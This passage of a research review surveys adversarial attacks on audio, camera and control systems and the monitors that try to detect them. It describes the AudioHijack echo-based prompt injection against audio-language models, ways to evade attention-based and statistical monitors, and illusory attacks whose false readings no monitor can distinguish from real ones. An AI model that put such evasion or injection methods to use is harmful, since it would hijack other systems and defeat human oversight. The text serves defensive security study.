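Attacks may still be possible at *Φ* = 14, although all 50 attempts failed. That result is compatible with a true success rate of several per cent, and Eisenhofer and colleagues note that other recordings or new attacks might work. Their attack was also limited because it set the gradient to zero for every component that the filter deleted. Gradients indicate how a small change to each component would affect the recogniser, so the attack got no direct signal that making a deleted component louder would restore it and help the attack.

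Eisenhofer and colleagues reported one attack designed to stay below the masking threshold and another that accounted for the filter, but none that did both. An attacker who combined the two might exploit the gap in the filter by making small changes to loud sounds. Nobody seems to have published a later attack on Dompteur, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from its designers.

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of six versions of each recording on a scale from 0 to 100. The versions were the original, a deliberately degraded copy, a masked attack on Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. There were two recordings each of speech, music and bird sounds. For the strongest filter, the researchers picked the attacks with the least noise, which made the test harder for Dompteur.

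The version of the recording explained about 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for bird sounds. Eisenhofer and colleagues concluded that people could clearly hear the attacks on Dompteur. But the statistical test compared all six versions together, including the original and the degraded copy, which were bound to differ, so it does not by itself show how noticeable an attack was at each margin. At *Φ* = 12, the attack was almost certainly audible because the perturbation has far more energy than the speech. The conclusion is weaker at *Φ* = 0, especially for someone who hears the recording once, without the original for comparison.

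In these tests, Dompteur made the attacker's two goals conflict when the margin was large enough. Small changes to loud sounds can still pass the filter, but in the few attacks on speech that succeeded at margins of 12 and 13 dB, the perturbation had far more energy than the speech. The defence then depends on somebody listening and responding to the noise.

### Changes that sound like a room

Listeners can hear something in a recording without finding it suspicious. They expect echoes in a recording made in a kitchen, for example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* made the same distinction for images, between a change that nobody can detect and an input that merely looks unsuspicious.

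Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their attack, AudioHijack, targets models that take a recording together with a spoken or written request and reply in words. For example, a user might ask such a model to summarise a meeting without knowing that somebody has tampered with the recording. The attacker wants the model to follow the instruction they added instead of the user's. The user may hear the recording too, so it must not sound suspicious.

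Chen and colleagues decided against masking, arguing that simple filtering can easily remove masked perturbations and citing Dompteur as evidence. This is a fair description of the 2018 attack, which failed completely against Dompteur, but it omits the informed attacks that succeeded at small margins.

AudioHijack instead makes the perturbation resemble room echo. An ordinary perturbation adds a new sound to the recording, whereas an echo consists of delayed, weaker copies of sounds already in it, so the echo has much the same mix of frequencies and gets louder and quieter with the recording. The attack adjusts the pattern of these copies until the model gives the response the attacker wants, while keeping the pattern close to a real room's.

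*ClearMask* (2025), which presents a way to protect voices from imitation, describes an earlier echo-based attack called AdvReverb. It also cites Haas's finding that people cannot distinguish echoes that fade quickly.

Deleting inaudible sound does not stop a change that people can hear but accept as natural. Chen and colleagues did not test AudioHijack against Dompteur, whose filter would probably leave much of the echo in place because the echo also alters the loud parts of the recording. A larger margin would remove more of the faint echo, but also more of the speech.

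It is less certain that listeners would accept AudioHijack's recordings. Chen and colleagues call them imperceptible but did not test them with people. Instead, they measured how much each attacked recording differed from a copy of the original with ordinary room echo added. For speech, this gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.27 dB, compared with 22.15 dB for the better of two ordinary perturbations. The higher figure doesn't count the echo as noise, so it shows only that the attacked recording sounds much like the original with echo added. A user who had never heard the original might not mind the echo, but one who knew that the recording came from a studio might.

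### Detecting the echo attack

Chen and colleagues tested several defences, starting with those that rely on the model itself. Warning the model about such attacks, with examples, reduced their success by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attack goals tested. Asking it to check whether its answer matched the user's request detected 28% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. This check did especially badly when the attack made the model refuse a request or claim that it could not hear the recording, since such answers do not look malicious.

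Chen and colleagues also tested WaveGuard, which applies feature squeezing to sound. It slightly distorts the audio, for example by rounding or filtering, and compares a recogniser's transcripts from before and after. Comparing an audio-language model's answers this way would not work, because the model can answer the same request in many different words, so they compared the probabilities it gave to possible next words instead.

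Chen and colleagues tested their adaptation of WaveGuard with four distortions. Its AUC, the chance that an attacked recording scores higher than a clean one, was below 0.6 with all four, while guessing would give 0.5. They suggest that the distortions did not remove the echo-like changes and that the model's probabilities were too unstable to compare. The second reason concerns their adaptation, so the result does not show how well the original WaveGuard would detect echo attacks on an ordinary speech recogniser.

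A related monitor hid part of the recording and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence in both directions. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much of the recording it hid. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of clean recordings, which is too high for most practical uses.

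The most successful monitor examines the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word of the answer. To make the model ignore the user's request, AudioHijack has to shift these weights from the request to the recording. The monitor subtracts the weights on the request from those on the recording in every part of the network, reduces the results to a few numbers, and uses a simple classifier to separate clean recordings from attacked ones.

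Chen and colleagues reported that the monitor had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that are attacked, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Given 100 attacked and 100 clean recordings, a monitor with these figures would flag 93 of the attacked ones and about two of the clean ones. Precision would be lower if attacks were rarer, even if the monitor worked just as well.

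They then let the attacker adapt by shifting the model's attention less strongly. The monitor's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so in the same example it would flag 69 attacked recordings and about eight clean ones. The adaptation lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between effectiveness and detectability. This is plausible because a model that does not attend to the recording cannot follow an instruction in it. But Yu and colleagues also had good reason to expect a conflict in their image monitor, and a better attack removed it. The informed attacker here only reduced one part of the attack and did not directly minimise the monitor's anomaly score. An attacker who did minimise it might find a pattern of attention that the classifier labels as normal and that still makes the model follow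 the instruction, so 0.69 is better read as an upper limit on the monitor's recall against a determined attacker.

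## Infrared light and ultrasound: signals outside human range

A perturbation hidden under other sounds has to stay fairly faint to go unnoticed. An out-of-band signal, such as infrared light or ultrasound, is outside the range of human senses but is still recorded by a sensor, so an attacker can make it much stronger before anyone sees or hears it. The attacker's main remaining problem is the monitor, which can be a serious one because these signals often leave unusual marks in the sensor's data.

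### How sensors record what people cannot sense

People can see light with wavelengths of up to about 760 nanometres. Typical camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light between about 780 and 1,000 nanometres, as Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, a study of attacks on traffic sign recognition. Most commercial cameras have a filter to block this light, which distorts colours, but some vehicle makers leave the filter out so that their cameras work better in the dark. Without the filter, near-infrared light adds to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so a sign that looks normal to a driver can have bright patches in the camera image.

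Microphones record ultrasound, which is sound above about 20,000 hertz, in a less direct way. A voice assistant's microphone has a filter that removes frequencies above the audible range, but the sound passes through a diaphragm and an amplifier before it reaches the filter. These parts are slightly nonlinear, so their output contains a small amount of the square of the input:

$$s_{\text{out}}=A\,s+B\,s^2$$

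Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, show the effect with two ultrasonic tones, at 38,000 and 40,000 hertz. If the tones are cos *a* and cos *b*, the squared term is

$$(\cos a+\cos b)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2a+\tfrac12\cos 2b+\cos(a+b)+\cos(b-a)$$

The first part is a constant. The next three are tones at 76,000, 80,000 and 78,000 hertz, which the filter removes along with the two original tones. The last is a tone at 2,000 hertz, the difference between the two original frequencies, and the filter lets it through. The recording therefore contains an audible tone that nobody in the room heard, because it arose inside the microphone. An ultrasonic voice command works the same way, with a spoken sentence in place of the single tone.

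The squared term also means that the attacker needs a strong signal, because halving the strength of both tones reduces the 2,000 hertz tone to a quarter. But loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so at high power the attacker's own loudspeaker starts to produce an audible version of the command. Earlier attacks avoided this by using little power, which limited them to about 1.5 metres from an Amazon Echo smart speaker. Roy and colleagues kept the sound leaking from the loudspeaker below the threshold of hearing and activated an Echo from about 7 metres in half of their attempts. The attack failed when doors and windows were closed.

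The eye's sensitivity also falls off gradually near the limit of vision, so a strong near-infrared source can look faintly red to someone who looks straight at it. People may also notice the attacker's equipment, even if they cannot see its light.

### Tests on traffic signs

Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, misled traffic sign recognition with reflections of infrared laser light. They also proposed a detector that caught 96% of the attacks. It relied on physical properties of the reflections, including the speckled texture characteristic of laser light. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used non-laser infrared light. They needed a different detector because this light does not produce the speckled texture strongly.

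Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns of near-infrared light onto real signs and filmed them with cameras that had no infrared filter. They made ten patterns for each of five attack goals, such as making the model read a speed limit of 100 as 30. They tested the attack in a brightly lit basement, in a car park and from a moving car. The table gives the success rates.

| Attacker's goal | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
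|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| A higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| A speed limit instead of a stop sign | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| No sign detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The figures for the moving car are shares of video frames, while the 90% in the outdoor test means that nine of the ten patterns worked. Infrared light without a pattern did not change the model's answer, so the pattern caused the errors. With a second type of camera sensor, the success rate for the first goal was 90%.

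The light on the signs in the basement and the car park averaged 1,000 lux, about the level of an overcast day. Full daylight is often more than ten times as bright, which reduces the effect of the attacker's light. In simulations with German signs, the success rate for the first goal fell from 96% in near darkness to 92% at 2,000 lux and 41% at 4,000. The tests therefore show a serious risk in moderate light, but not in bright sunshine.

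The attack that Kühr and colleagues tested depends even more on low light. Their source draws an infrared shape over a short period instead of showing all of it at once. A camera captures the whole shape only if its exposure lasts long enough. Daylight exposures are too short, so the attack is limited to conditions such as twilight and night.

They filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres and measured the share of frames that each model misclassified. In dim indoor conditions, a ResNet-50 misclassified at least 99.7% of the stop sign frames at every distance. A ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, misclassified between 41% and 100%, depending on the distance and the shape. The speed limit sign was harder to attack from 5 metres, where the two models misclassified between 2% and 17% of frames, but much easier from further away. At night, under car headlights,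 the ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of both signs, while the ConvNeXt's error rate ranged from 0.21% to 100%.

The same recordings fooled most of the ten other models that Kühr and colleagues tried, at least from a distance. Many of them recognised the stop sign at 5 metres, but that would leave a car little time to react. When a real car approached the speed limit sign at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, seven models misclassified between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the model and the run. With the infrared light switched off, nearly all models recognised the signs almost without error, even though the equipment was still in front of them.

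Both studies tested image recognition models, not complete commercial vehicles. Neither tested whether passers-by or drivers would notice the attack. The light itself is practically invisible, so that probably depends on how well the attacker can hide the equipment.

### Colours and shapes that give infrared light away

Camera sensors record near-infrared light as red, purple or magenta, depending on how strongly it affects each colour. It appears magenta with the sensor Kühr and colleagues used. Their monitor looks for areas of the image where all three colours are close to their maximum, then checks the surrounding pixels. It raises an alarm if very high values are more common in red and in blue than in green.

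The monitor flagged only two of about 27,000 clean images. Its true positive rate ranged from 55% to 99% across tests and was highest, at 98.9%, for the stop sign at night. The low false positive rate is encouraging, but the clean images came from the same few scenes as the attacked ones. A car also encounters brake lights, shop signs and sunsets, some of which could produce similar colours. The defender also has to adjust the monitor to each type of sensor.

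Zimmer and colleagues found that their infrared light raised the red values most, but their monitor uses the pattern instead of the colour. A traffic sign normally contains few separate shapes, while their attack covers it with many patches. The monitor runs Segment Anything, a model that divides an image into regions, and raises an alarm if the number of regions exceeds a threshold.

| | Stationary camera | Moving car |
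|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold for the number of regions | 22 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 3.4% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 75% |
| F1 score | 99% | 85% |

The monitor did worse from the moving car, probably because in many of the images the sign was far away and too small to divide into regions reliably. The 99% figure for the stationary camera is probably optimistic, because Zimmer and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same images they used to measure performance. They also had only 54 clean images, so a monitor with a true false positive rate of 5% would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them.

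An attacker could also try to use fewer patches. In the simulations, this made the attack less successful, in one case by about 35%, so fooling the model conflicts somewhat with passing the monitor. Zimmer and colleagues did not design their patterns to evade the monitor, so it is unknown how strong this conflict would be for an attacker who did. The colour of infrared light may be harder to disguise than the number of patches, because it depends largely on the sensor. Weaker light that leaves no pixels near their maximum would probably pass the colour monitor, but it might also fool the model less often.

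General defences gave only partial protection. Median smoothing, one of the ways feature squeezing simplifies inputs, reduced the success rate of the simulated attack from 95% to 62%. Training the model on adversarial images reduced it to 63%. An infrared pattern made of larger patches can survive smoothing.

### Traces of an ultrasonic command

When a microphone turns an ultrasonic command into audible speech, the recording also contains a by-product of the squared term. If *v* is the spoken command, Roy and colleagues show that the part of the output that passes the filter is

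$$s_{\text{low}}=\frac{B}{2}\,\big(1+2v+v^2\big)$$

The speech recogniser responds to the *2v* term, which is an ordinary recording of the command. The *v²* term is much weaker, but it adds sound below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost no energy. For example, squaring a voice with components at 120 and 130 hertz produces a component at the difference, 10 hertz. Sound below 50 hertz that rises and falls with the voice therefore suggests an attack.

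In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent ultrasonic commands to 16 types of device with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and succeeded on nearly all of them. They also made the first well-known test of whether software could detect such commands. Their detector used 15 features of the recording to tell attacks from normal speech, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly, seven of each kind. This shows that detection is possible, but the test was too small to show how reliable it is. A detector that caught only two thirds of attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

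Roy and colleagues tested their detector, LipRead, on far more data, about 5 hours of human commands and 7 hours of attacks. They first tried measuring only the energy below 50 hertz, but fans, air conditioning and wind caused false alarms, and quiet attacks left too little energy to detect. LipRead therefore also measures whether the low-frequency energy follows the loudness of the voice. A third measurement compares the highest and lowest points of the sound wave. Because *v²* is never negative, it makes the wave lopsided, while a normal voice's wave is fairly balanced.

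Roy and colleagues expected these measurements to put an attacker in a bind, because adding low-frequency noise can hide the connection with the voice but also raises the energy below 50 hertz, which is itself suspicious. They tested 4,000 altered attack signals, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more careful changes. Some still resembled genuine commands on the first two measurements, so the researchers added the third. The final detector had a precision of 97% and a recall of 98%, and stayed accurate when they added four kinds of noise to hide the traces.

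This was a more serious test against an informed attacker than most image monitors received at the time, but the attacks mainly added noise and did not search systematically for a signal that would pass the detector. An attacker could also try to cancel the trace with a second sound. Roy and colleagues considered this almost impossible, because the attacker would have to know exactly how both sounds change on their way to the microphone. They did not prove that the detector was secure, and their experience with the first two measurements suggests caution.

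### Newer phones and newer attacks

Ultrasonic commands still work on much more recent phones. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent them through a tabletop instead of the air. They tested six phones, from the Samsung Galaxy S6 to the Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6. Their attack activated the voice assistants with a median success rate of at least 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for an earlier tabletop attack. For complete commands, such as turning on the camera, the median was at least 82.8%.

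Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that detection can come too late, because the assistant may carry out a command before the user sees a warning. A detector that switches off the microphone also interrupts normal use. Their defence instead jams the attack with a quiet high-frequency signal that the phone plays continuously through its own loudspeaker. During an attack, the microphone's nonlinearity mixes this signal with the attacker's ultrasound, which garbles the command. Ordinary speech stays intelligible because it contains no strong ultrasound to mix with the signal.

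The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts in each of three kinds of attack at a distance of 50 centimetres, and normal commands still worked. None of these attacks was designed to overcome the jamming. The jamming signal is centred on 18,000 hertz, which some people may be able to hear. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18,000 and 20,000 hertz in their attack because children can hear them.

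Attackers may also learn to leave weaker traces. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) studies near-ultrasonic attacks on language models that take spoken requests, and its attack compensates in advance for the distortion that microphones add. LipRead depends on that distortion, so its 2018 results may not hold for such an attack.

### Filtering the signal out

An infrared filter blocks the attacker's light before the sensor records it. When Kühr and colleagues tested a sensor without a filter, the ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt misclassified every image. With a filter on the same sensor, both models classified every image correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter works against any infrared pattern, even if the attacker knows about the filter. It cannot cause a false alarm, but it gives no warning that somebody has tampered with a sign.

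The main drawback of infrared filters is that they make cameras see less well at night. Zimmer and colleagues note that infrared light helps vehicle cameras find lane markings and gives them more information about their surroundings in the dark. They consider filters impractical for this reason and because fitting them to the many cameras in existing cars would be expensive. Neither study measured how many more signs or lane markings a camera with a filter would miss at night, so it is hard to say whether the protection would justify the poorer night vision. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering signs with infrared-absorbing film, but this made the signs considerably harder to recognise in normal light.

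*How does IR light influence camera color reproduction?*, by the camera maker Adimec, describes three options for a camera that must work day and night: a filter that slides away at night, a fixed filter that admits a selected band of infrared light, or no infrared-blocking filter. The sliding filter would protect a car in daylight but not at night, when the attack by Kühr and colleagues works best. The fixed filter would still allow attacks that use light in the admitted band.

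Filtering should be less of a drawback for a microphone, because speech recognition does not need ultrasound, but the filter has to act before the nonlinear parts of the circuit. Dompteur, which deletes inaudible sound in software, would act too late, since by then the command consists of audible speech frequencies. Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound, and found that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted their attack well. The results on newer phones suggest that not all manufacturers have solved the problem. *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes protecting voice assistants with acoustic metamaterials (structures designed to control sound), notes that changing commercial microphones and adding external filters are both difficult in practice. Manufacturers could instead install software such as LipRead on existing devices.

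Some cameras cannot use an infrared-blocking filter because they depend on infrared light. Those that monitor drivers and passengers usually light the cabin with near-infrared light, which works in complete darkness without distracting anyone, according to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026). These cameras can fail even without an attacker. Most glasses let near-infrared light through, but lenses with a coating that blocks it can hide the driver's eyes, and the system may not warn that it has stopped tracking them. To protect such cameras, a defender has to detect abnormal images or compare the images with data from another sensor.

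## Sequences of observations: how much any monitor can detect

A camera records many images every second, so a monitor can use more than one to reach a decision. This matters most in control systems, where a program reads its sensors, acts and reads them again, often thousands of times. An attacker who alters the readings has to make both the individual readings and the whole sequence look normal. If the statistics of clean and attacked readings are known, it is possible to calculate a limit on how well any monitor can detect the attack.

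### How evidence builds up

Suppose a thermometer's readings vary randomly by about 1 degree and an attacker adds 0.2 degrees to each. Nobody could detect this from one reading, because clean readings are often that high. But averaging many readings largely cancels the random variation and leaves the added 0.2 degrees. The average of 400 readings varies by only about 0.05 degrees, so the attacker has shifted it by four times its normal variation.

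The order of the readings can also be abnormal even when each reading is normal. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which causes the same kind of error in image after image. They simulated such faults by adding random noise to sensor readings. Partway through each run, the noise values began to depend on earlier ones, while the strength of the noise stayed the same.

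PEDM, one of the monitors Nasvytis and colleagues tested, predicts the next reading from the current reading and the program's action, then scores the prediction error. When the readings consisted only of noise, its AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. DEXTER, which they designed, instead calculates statistics over the last ten steps. Its AUC was 0.89 for one kind of dependence and 0.83 for another. But DEXTER was much worse at detecting some sudden faults. When a strong outside force acted on a simulated cart, PEDM detected it almost immediately, while DEXTER had not raised an alarm after 200 steps.

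For these alarms, both monitors added up their anomaly scores over time using CUSUM, a rule from 1954:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\big)$$

*A_t* is the anomaly score at step *t*, *Ā* is the average score on clean data, and the alarm goes off when the running total *S_t* passes a threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long normal period does not make a later attack harder to detect. If clean scores average 1.0, attacked scores average 1.1 and the threshold is 5, the alarm goes off after roughly 50 attacked steps, even if many clean scores exceed 1.1.

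Adding up scores helps only if the scores respond to the change. With CUSUM, DEXTER detected the altered noise after 20 steps on average for one kind of dependence and 28 for the other. PEDM, using the same rule, detected neither within 200 steps.

Collecting evidence also takes time, during which an attacker can do damage. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) reports that a monitor accumulating evidence over a window raised its alarm later than monitors judging single moments. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) measured the delay on recordings from a water-treatment test plant. In an attack on the water level that lasted more than eight minutes, a monitor based on KL divergence raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, while two neural-network monitors took 88 and 112.5 seconds.

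A monitor that watches over time can also mistake normal changes for an attack. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 monitors on simulated faults and found that anomaly scores often drift upwards during fault-free runs. When they compared late steps with early ones, eight of the monitors appeared to detect a fault in these clean runs. They therefore compared each faulty run with a clean run at the same time step. Under this stricter test, averaging their own monitor's score over 20 steps instead of one still raised its AUC by 0.040 for faults of medium severity.

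### The best possible test

Suppose the defender knows exactly how likely each reading is with and without the attack. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed readings under attack divided by their probability in normal operation. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that raising an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold gives the highest true positive rate of any test with the same false positive rate. For independent readings, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, much as anomaly scores do in CUSUM.

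KL divergence measures how quickly this evidence builds up on average. Christian Cachin's 1998 paper *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* used it to define how well a hidden message is concealed. The paper treated the search for a message as a statistical test between ordinary and altered files. If the KL divergence between the two is zero, the searcher can only guess, and if it is small, the searcher can do only slightly better than guessing. The pixel costs that steganographers use are based on the same measure.

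Song, Kong and You, in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, point out that Cachin's definition is incomplete because the number of samples also affects detection. For *n* independent readings, the limit is

$$n\cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;d(\alpha,\beta)$$

$$d(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}$$

*P* is the distribution of a clean reading, *Q* is the distribution of an attacked one, *α* is the false positive rate and *β* is the share of attacks the monitor misses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

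The limit holds because the monitor's output depends only on the readings. The quantity *d* is also a KL divergence, between the monitor's alarm rates on clean and attacked sequences. Processing the readings cannot make the two kinds of sequence easier to tell apart, so *d* cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked sequences. For independent readings, that divergence is *n* times the divergence for one.

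If both error rates are to be 5%, *d* is 2.65 nats. In the thermometer example, each reading contributes 0.02 nats if the random variation follows a bell curve, so the defender needs at least 133 readings. Under the same limit, an attack can be too brief to detect reliably. If it contributes less than about 0.017 nats in total, no monitor with a false positive rate of 5% can catch more than 10% of such attacks.

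Readings from a real system usually depend on earlier ones. The divergence between sequences still limits what any monitor can detect, but it is no longer *n* times the divergence for a single reading. Noise that looks normal at every step but has an abnormal order adds nothing to the divergence when a monitor examines each reading separately, but it can add a lot when the monitor takes previous readings into account.

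### Lying without changing the frequencies

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) asked how much damage an attacker can do while keeping this divergence small. Their simplest example has two states, here called A and B. Each episode starts in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3. The victim, a program, observes the state, chooses one of two actions and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. The attacker can change only what the victim observes.

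Without an attack, the victim's average reward, or return, is 1. An attacker who always lies, showing B for A and A for B, reduces it to 0. But the victim now observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so a monitor can detect the lie from the frequencies.

A more careful attacker always lies when the state is A, but only half the time when it is B. The victim then observes A in half of the B episodes, which is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third of all episodes. The frequencies are exactly what they should be, so no monitor that sees only these observations can do better than guess. The victim's return is 1/6, so perfect concealment costs the attacker a sixth of the possible damage. (The returns fit a reward of 2 for the correct action in A, 1/2 for the correct action in B and nothing for a wrong one.)

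An attacker can also accept a small risk of detection to do more damage. In every row of the table below, the attacker always lies in A.

| Lies in B | Episodes in which the victim observes A | KL divergence per episode | Episodes needed for 5% error rates | Victim's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 0 | No number is enough | 0.17 |
| 60.3% | 40.2% | 0.010 nats | At least 265 | 0.13 |
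| 75% | 50% | 0.057 nats | At least 47 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 66.7% | 0.231 nats | At least 12 | 0 |

For the attacker who always lies, the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac13\ln\frac{1/3}{2/3}+\tfrac23\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3}=\tfrac13\ln 2\approx 0.23$$

and 2.65 divided by 0.231 is 11.5, so the defender needs at least 12 episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the divergence of this attack at about 0.11, but the probabilities they give lead to 0.231 nats.

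The limit is a minimum number of episodes, and even the best test may need more. After 12 episodes, the best test for detecting an attacker who always lies still makes each kind of error about 12% of the time. It needs 23 episodes to bring both error rates below 5%.

A monitor that can stop as soon as it has enough evidence needs fewer episodes on average. Here, each observation of A doubles the likelihood ratio and each observation of B halves it. The monitor could raise an alarm once As outnumber Bs by five, and conclude that there is no attack once Bs outnumber As by five. It would be wrong 3% of the time and need about 14 episodes on average. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) uses a limit of the same form for such monitors, with the expected number of observations in place of *n*. About 14 is the lowest average that this limit allows at a 3% error rate.

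If the divergence per episode is fixed above zero, the evidence grows for as long as the attack continues. An attacker must cut that divergence to a tenth to remain equally hard to detect over ten times as many episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how many observations the victim will collect, which makes a safe divergence hard to choose.

### Four simulated control tasks

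Franzmeyer and colleagues then ran tests in four standard simulations. The victim had to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), swing up and balance a pendulum (Pendulum), or make a one-legged figure (Hopper) or a two-legged figure (HalfCheetah) move forwards. Its monitor was PEDM with the CUSUM rule, set to flag about 3% of clean episodes.

The experiments compared three kinds of attack. The ordinary attack, from earlier research, was designed only to reduce the victim's return. The learned illusory attack was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that increased when the estimated divergence exceeded a limit. In these two attacks, the change at each step had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.2, with the readings scaled so that the largest was 1.

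The perfect illusory attack had no such limit. It showed the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, such as a pole leaning left instead of right, followed by a simulation that responded to the victim's actions. The victim was in effect controlling the simulation instead of the real system. Mirrored starting positions are just as likely as real ones in these tasks, so the false readings have the same statistics as genuine ones.

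The table gives the victim's return, with the share of episodes the monitor flagged in brackets. Returns are on a different scale for each task.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
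| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The monitor caught nearly every ordinary attack but hardly any illusory ones. With the smaller limit of 0.05, it caught 76% to 100% of the ordinary attacks and at most 1.5% of the learned illusory attacks. Concealment usually reduced the damage, but the size of the reduction varied widely. In CartPole, the learned illusory attack was almost as harmful as the ordinary one. In Hopper, the perfect illusory attack reduced the victim's return by only 29%.

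The results for the perfect attack apply to any monitor that sees only these readings, and the flagged episodes are the usual false alarms. The evidence for the learned attack is weaker. During training, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the gap between each false reading and the one the system's dynamics predicted in place of the true divergence, and they adjusted the limit to this monitor's sensitivity. In HalfCheetah, the monitor flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1% of the clean ones, so the attacked readings may have been more regular than real ones. A monitor that also flagged unusually low scores might detect them.

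Better monitors also exist now. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, their monitor had an average AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and took less than a hundredth of the time to score each step. The tests used faults such as sensor noise and stuck motors rather than attacks, so they do not show how well the monitor would detect a learned illusory attack. Nasvytis and colleagues named illusory attacks as a reason to watch for patterns over time, but did not test their monitor, DEXTER, against such attacks.

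### What people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten university students a video of the normal CartPole and Pendulum systems, then short clips with and without attacks, and asked whether each clip showed the same system as the first video. The students did not know the purpose of the study, so they were not looking for attacks.

They judged 81% of the clips with one ordinary attack and 83% with another to be different from the introduction. The figure was 32% for the learned illusory attack and 34% for clips without an attack, a difference that was not statistically significant.

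The study had only ten participants, who rejected a third of the normal clips, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The clips were also short, with 100 frames for Pendulum and only ten for CartPole, which left little time for evidence to build up. Franzmeyer and colleagues also put an extra limit on the largest change in the illusory attacks they showed, so these were not quite the same attacks that the monitor had missed. In a longer study, people might learn to recognise the learned attack.

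### Agents that remember earlier images

In these four tasks, the victim received a few numbers describing positions and speeds. Many newer agents work from images and keep an internal memory that combines each image with earlier ones. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked one such agent, DreamerV3, and found that its memory dilutes a perturbation that affects only one image. Attacks that treat each image separately also produce perturbations that change sharply from one frame to the next.

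Wang and colleagues restricted the perturbation to a small set of patterns and made it change gradually. In a simulated walking task, their attack reduced the agent's reward by 26%, while an older attack reduced it by only 2% and varied much more between frames. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 24 steps, far more than the changes people noticed in Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs.

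A smooth perturbation is less likely to flicker, but it may be easier for a monitor to detect over time. If the same pattern stays in the image for many frames, its effect accumulates like the 0.2 degrees added to the thermometer. An attacker who needs a lasting effect on the agent's memory may therefore leave the kind of trace that DEXTER and CUSUM are designed to detect. Wang and colleagues assessed concealment by the smoothness of the perturbations and the similarity of the images, neither of which measures this risk.

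### What each side has to know

The perfect illusory attack depends on an accurate simulation of the system. Franzmeyer and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew how the system responds to every action, which is much easier to arrange in a simulated task than in a factory. An attacker who knew less would have to learn these responses by watching the system, and any remaining errors would appear in the false readings.

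*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses an attacker who watches the system for a while, builds a model of it and then replaces the real readings with ones from the model. The defender has learned how much reward to expect after each action in each state. If the attacker's model is wrong, the rewards and states that follow an action no longer match this expectation on average.

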